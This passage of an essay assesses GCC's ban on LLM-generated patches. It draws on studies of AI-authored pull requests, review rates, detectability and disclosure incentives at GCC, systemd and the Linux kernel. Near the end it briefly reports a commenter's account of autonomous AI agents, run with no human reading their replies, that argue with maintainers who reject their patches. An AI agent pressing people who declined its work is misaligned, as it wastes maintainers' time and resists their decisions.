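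Albert's record is strong evidence against the claim that LLM code is always garbage. It is weaker evidence that such code is worth reviewers' time. The log doesn't show how long they spent on it, and Albert credited reviewers who had "engaged seriously" with his patches. He was also an unusually good case, because he came back to repair his work.

Other GCC developers discussed where LLM code might be safe. GCC Newspaper reports that Biener hoped for "sensible use of LLMs for GCC", such as finishing neglected changes to the compiler, but didn't think LLMs were ready to implement new features. Eric Botcazou agreed, and wanted to limit LLM changes to small areas so that any mistakes would stay there. Thomas Koenig thought reviewers should take special care with such patches, and suggested including the prompts in the commit. Giacomo Tesio said his company already required this, and that the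 prompts had helped its developers learn which problems might otherwise go unnoticed. Botcazou replied that a prompt couldn't replace a description written for people.

GCC could easily have loosened a policy along these lines as LLMs improved, first allowing local fixes, then larger changes and finally new features. The July policy doesn't distinguish between these kinds of change. It treats a 100-line repair to one function the same as a 5,000-line optimisation, and better LLMs don't change the result for either.

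### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, while Albert's record covers only one man. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

Early adopters of AI were already much more productive than their coworkers, so comparing the two groups directly would have overstated the tools' benefit. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed.

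The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Individual developers' use of AI was associated with about a 1.5-fold increase, and He and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the rest was due to AI. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

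This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. It is much weaker evidence that the code had no more bugs than before, because developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. Customers of the company's online service will often notice a fault within days, but a compiler bug that affects only one processor may go unnoticed for years.

Code review changed much more. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with at least one human review fell from 89 percent in early 2025 to 68 percent, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share with a review that included a written comment fell from 39 percent to 21 percent. AI reviewed more of the changes instead, about 84 percent by the end.

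GCC's policy rules out this solution, since an LLM may support a human's review but not replace it. LLVM's draft policy has a similar limit. If AI doubled the number of good patches sent to GCC, its maintainers would have to spend more hours reviewing or let the patches wait. At the company, AI-authored pull requests also took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

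AI reviewers could still save GCC some time. Luca Boccassi helps maintain systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems. He has described a bug he introduced while applying other people's review comments. Four core maintainers checked the code and missed the bug, but an AI reviewer found it at once.

Most importantly for GCC, the study found that starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The company's oldest code dated from 2012, while GCC was first released in 1987. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference, but GCC is closer to the older group in both age and technology.

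The company also put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, and in April 2026 it paid an average of $856 per developer for one such tool. Many GCC contributors would have to pay for these tools themselves. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to a typical result.

### Open-source projects and a compiler's needs

Studies of open-source projects also find that AI-assisted work often gets little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that nobody else reviewed or commented on 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people made with AI, or on about 60 percent of the closed ones. Contributors who had written little or none of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes merged in less than a day on average, with less scrutiny than core members got. For pull requests that people wrote without AI, these contributors waited longer. A high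 acceptance rate for AI code is therefore weak evidence of its quality, because in many cases nobody seems to have checked it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17 percent of their pull requests contained traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces, and the review rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors caused it.

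The study also looked at "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Other people reviewed less than 30 percent of these operators' pull requests. But the group's rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

How much time AI saves an individual developer is also uncertain. In an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them faster. This is a reason for caution about Albert's impression that he couldn't have fixed so many bugs so quickly without AI, although the experiment used tools from early 2025, and newer ones are much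 better.

Code can also work and still be hard to accept. In a March 2026 note, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that many pull requests that pass SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems, would not be merged. In the discussion *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (mustaphah, 2026), a programmer described asking an LLM for a fairly simple piece of Rust code. The result worked but was about 480 lines long and hard to follow. The programmer asked the LLM to simplify it and got a version of more than 600 lines, which was easier to follow but still seemed excessive.

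Some of these problems are smaller for a compiler than for most software, and others are larger. GCC has extensive tests, which let an LLM find and correct many of its own mistakes before a person sees the patch. Maintainers also have to approve changes, so a stranger's patch is less likely to be merged unread. But people need to be able to understand GCC's code for decades, and a reviewer may need to understand a large part of the compiler to judge a small change. Long and awkward code therefore does more harm to GCC than to a company that may replace its program in five years.

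The studies are a good reason to reject the idea that LLM code is too bad for any serious project. They also suggest that GCC could have too few reviewers even if the average LLM patch were as good as the average human one.

### Whether reviewers can tell

If maintainers can't recognise LLM code, a ban depends on contributors' honesty. People who discussed GCC's announcement at LWN disagreed sharply about whether maintainers can recognise it, as lechynte.srht.site recounts. Boccassi wrote that the code a competent programmer produces with a recent model is "simply indistinguishable". He said there are only good and bad pull requests, and that systemd had dropped its disclosure rule because it had become pointless.

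Alejandro Colomar, who maintains the Linux manual pages, wrote that he could easily tell when a newcomer had used AI for anything non-trivial. The AI too often made "fundamental mistakes 2 lines away from having the same thing done perfectly". When he confronted contributors, they admitted using AI. Some rewrote their patches by hand and others left.

Both may be right, because Colomar was writing about newcomers and Boccassi about competent programmers. But each also has a selection problem. Suppose 100 people submit LLM code to a project that bans it, 60 carelessly and 40 after thorough editing. A maintainer spots 50 of the careless patches, asks about them, and gets 50 confessions. The maintainer has been right every time and may reasonably conclude that AI code is easy to recognise, but has missed half of it. Colomar's confessions show that his suspicions were usually correct, but not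 how many AI-written patches he never suspected.

Boccassi can know that a good patch came from an LLM only if he made it himself or somebody told him. The people who tell him are probably more skilled and more open than the average contributor. His claim is also partly circular, because whenever an AI patch is easy to recognise, he can say that the programmer wasn't competent enough.

A fair test would give maintainers a mix of human and LLM patches without saying which were which, then count both the LLM patches they missed and the human patches they wrongly suspected. Albert's patches can't be used for this test because he had been more open with the reviewers in private about his AI use.

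A developer of another compiler gave Boccassi some support on Hacker News. The developer lets an agent work on a narrow task in the background, then reviews the result line by line and edits it heavily before showing it to anyone. The developer wrote that this removes "basically all AI smells in practice". GCC would still decline a long patch made this way.

How much undetected AI code matters depends on the reason for the ban. If GCC only wants to keep out bad code, a good LLM patch that goes undetected does little harm, since reviewers have accepted it on its merits. A developer on the Linux kernel mailing list made a similar distinction, writing that it was impossible to enforce disclosure but "still easy to catch people using AI irresponsibly". If GCC is worried about copyright, the undetected patch is a bigger problem than an obvious one that reviewers reject, because it stays in the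 compiler without a label and nobody can find it if its legal status becomes important.

The current rule at systemd fits the quality reason much better than the copyright reason. It treats AI like older tools that edit text automatically, and forbids crediting it as an author or co-author. Contributors must do the thinking and planning before using it, and be able to explain why they made each choice. If they can't show they understand the code, they lose the maintainers' trust and may lose the right to contribute.

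Christian Brauner, who wanted to simplify the kernel's disclosure label, wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that he had got systemd to adopt this rule. A reviewer can enforce it by asking questions, without proving how the author wrote the code. The rule also makes authors responsible for checking that their work is compatible with systemd's licence, but an author who has used an LLM still can't answer Wakely's question about where the code came from.

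Another kernel developer in the same discussion wanted contributors to disclose AI use in the message that accompanies a patch, but not in the permanent history. That would be enough for a reviewer deciding how closely to check the patch, but much less useful to a lawyer looking for LLM code ten years later.

### Rules that punish honesty

In the LWN discussion, the commenter quotemstr wrote that "unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty". GCC's rule does reward dishonesty in some cases. If two people submit equally good 100-line LLM patches and only one adds "Assisted-by:", GCC declines the labeled patch and reviews the other. The incentive to omit the label is weaker for short patches and tests, since maintainers may accept those with the label.

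Albert's case partly supports quotemstr. He had kept quiet partly because GCC's policy was unclear, and when he spoke up, Andrea Pinski wanted his patches rejected. Anyone else in Albert's position who read that exchange had good reason to say nothing. A clear rule at least removes the uncertainty, and GCC now asks people to guide contributors who have broken it, a gentler response than Pinski's.

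The commenter dskoll replied to quotemstr that people who deliberately break rules "eventually slip up", because they have to answer questions for years about code they didn't write, and a community based on reputation will notice. This is a good argument about people who don't understand their patches, but it doesn't apply so well to someone like Albert, who could explain his.

The Linux kernel accepts AI code, and its experience suggests that contributors don't always disclose AI use even when they won't be punished for it. Jeff Layton wrote on the kernel mailing list in July that people didn't universally follow the labelling rule, and he thought it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, asked on the same list to keep the rule because the labels were already useful for many patches in his areas. Incomplete labelling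 can therefore still help reviewers, but they can't assume that an unlabelled patch is free of AI code.

A ban can be useful even if it doesn't catch everyone. A Hacker News commenter described agents whose owners set them loose on popular projects to raise their own profiles, with no human reading the replies. According to the commenter, these agents tend to argue when a maintainer simply turns them away, but so far they seem to follow a written policy. A rule that relies on voluntary compliance may therefore work rather well for this kind of submission.

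Some GCC developers have continued to disclose AI use. In GCC's Fortran log, Paul Thomas credited Claude, Anthropic's LLM, on two fixes in June. On 20 October, almost three months after the ban, he marked another change as "assisted by Claude Haiku". The change added two functions and altered four files, so the patch was very probably longer than 15 lines. The log doesn't show which lines Claude wrote, if any, so outsiders can't tell whether the change complied with the policy. If Claude wrote one of the functions, GCC accepted a patch that its policy required it to decline.

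The ban has also discouraged at least one person who might have contributed openly, a Hacker News commenter who wrote that they had decided not to submit the GCC patches they were developing. The commenter had once written a feature by hand that let GCC produce Linux system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) directly, but lost the work when a hard drive failed. With AI's help, they restarted the project and got further than on the first attempt. They had also planned a warning for C programmers who read the wrong field of a certain kind of data structure.

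It is hard to say how much GCC has lost here. Another commenter doubted that GCC would have merged the system-call patches, since programs can already make those calls through the standard library. The first commenter replied that the library doesn't support all of them and took years to add one well-known call. On copyright grounds, GCC would have to decline the patches however good they were, unless the first commenter rewrote them without using the LLM's code. If quality were the only concern, a maintainer could read the patches and decide whether to merge them.
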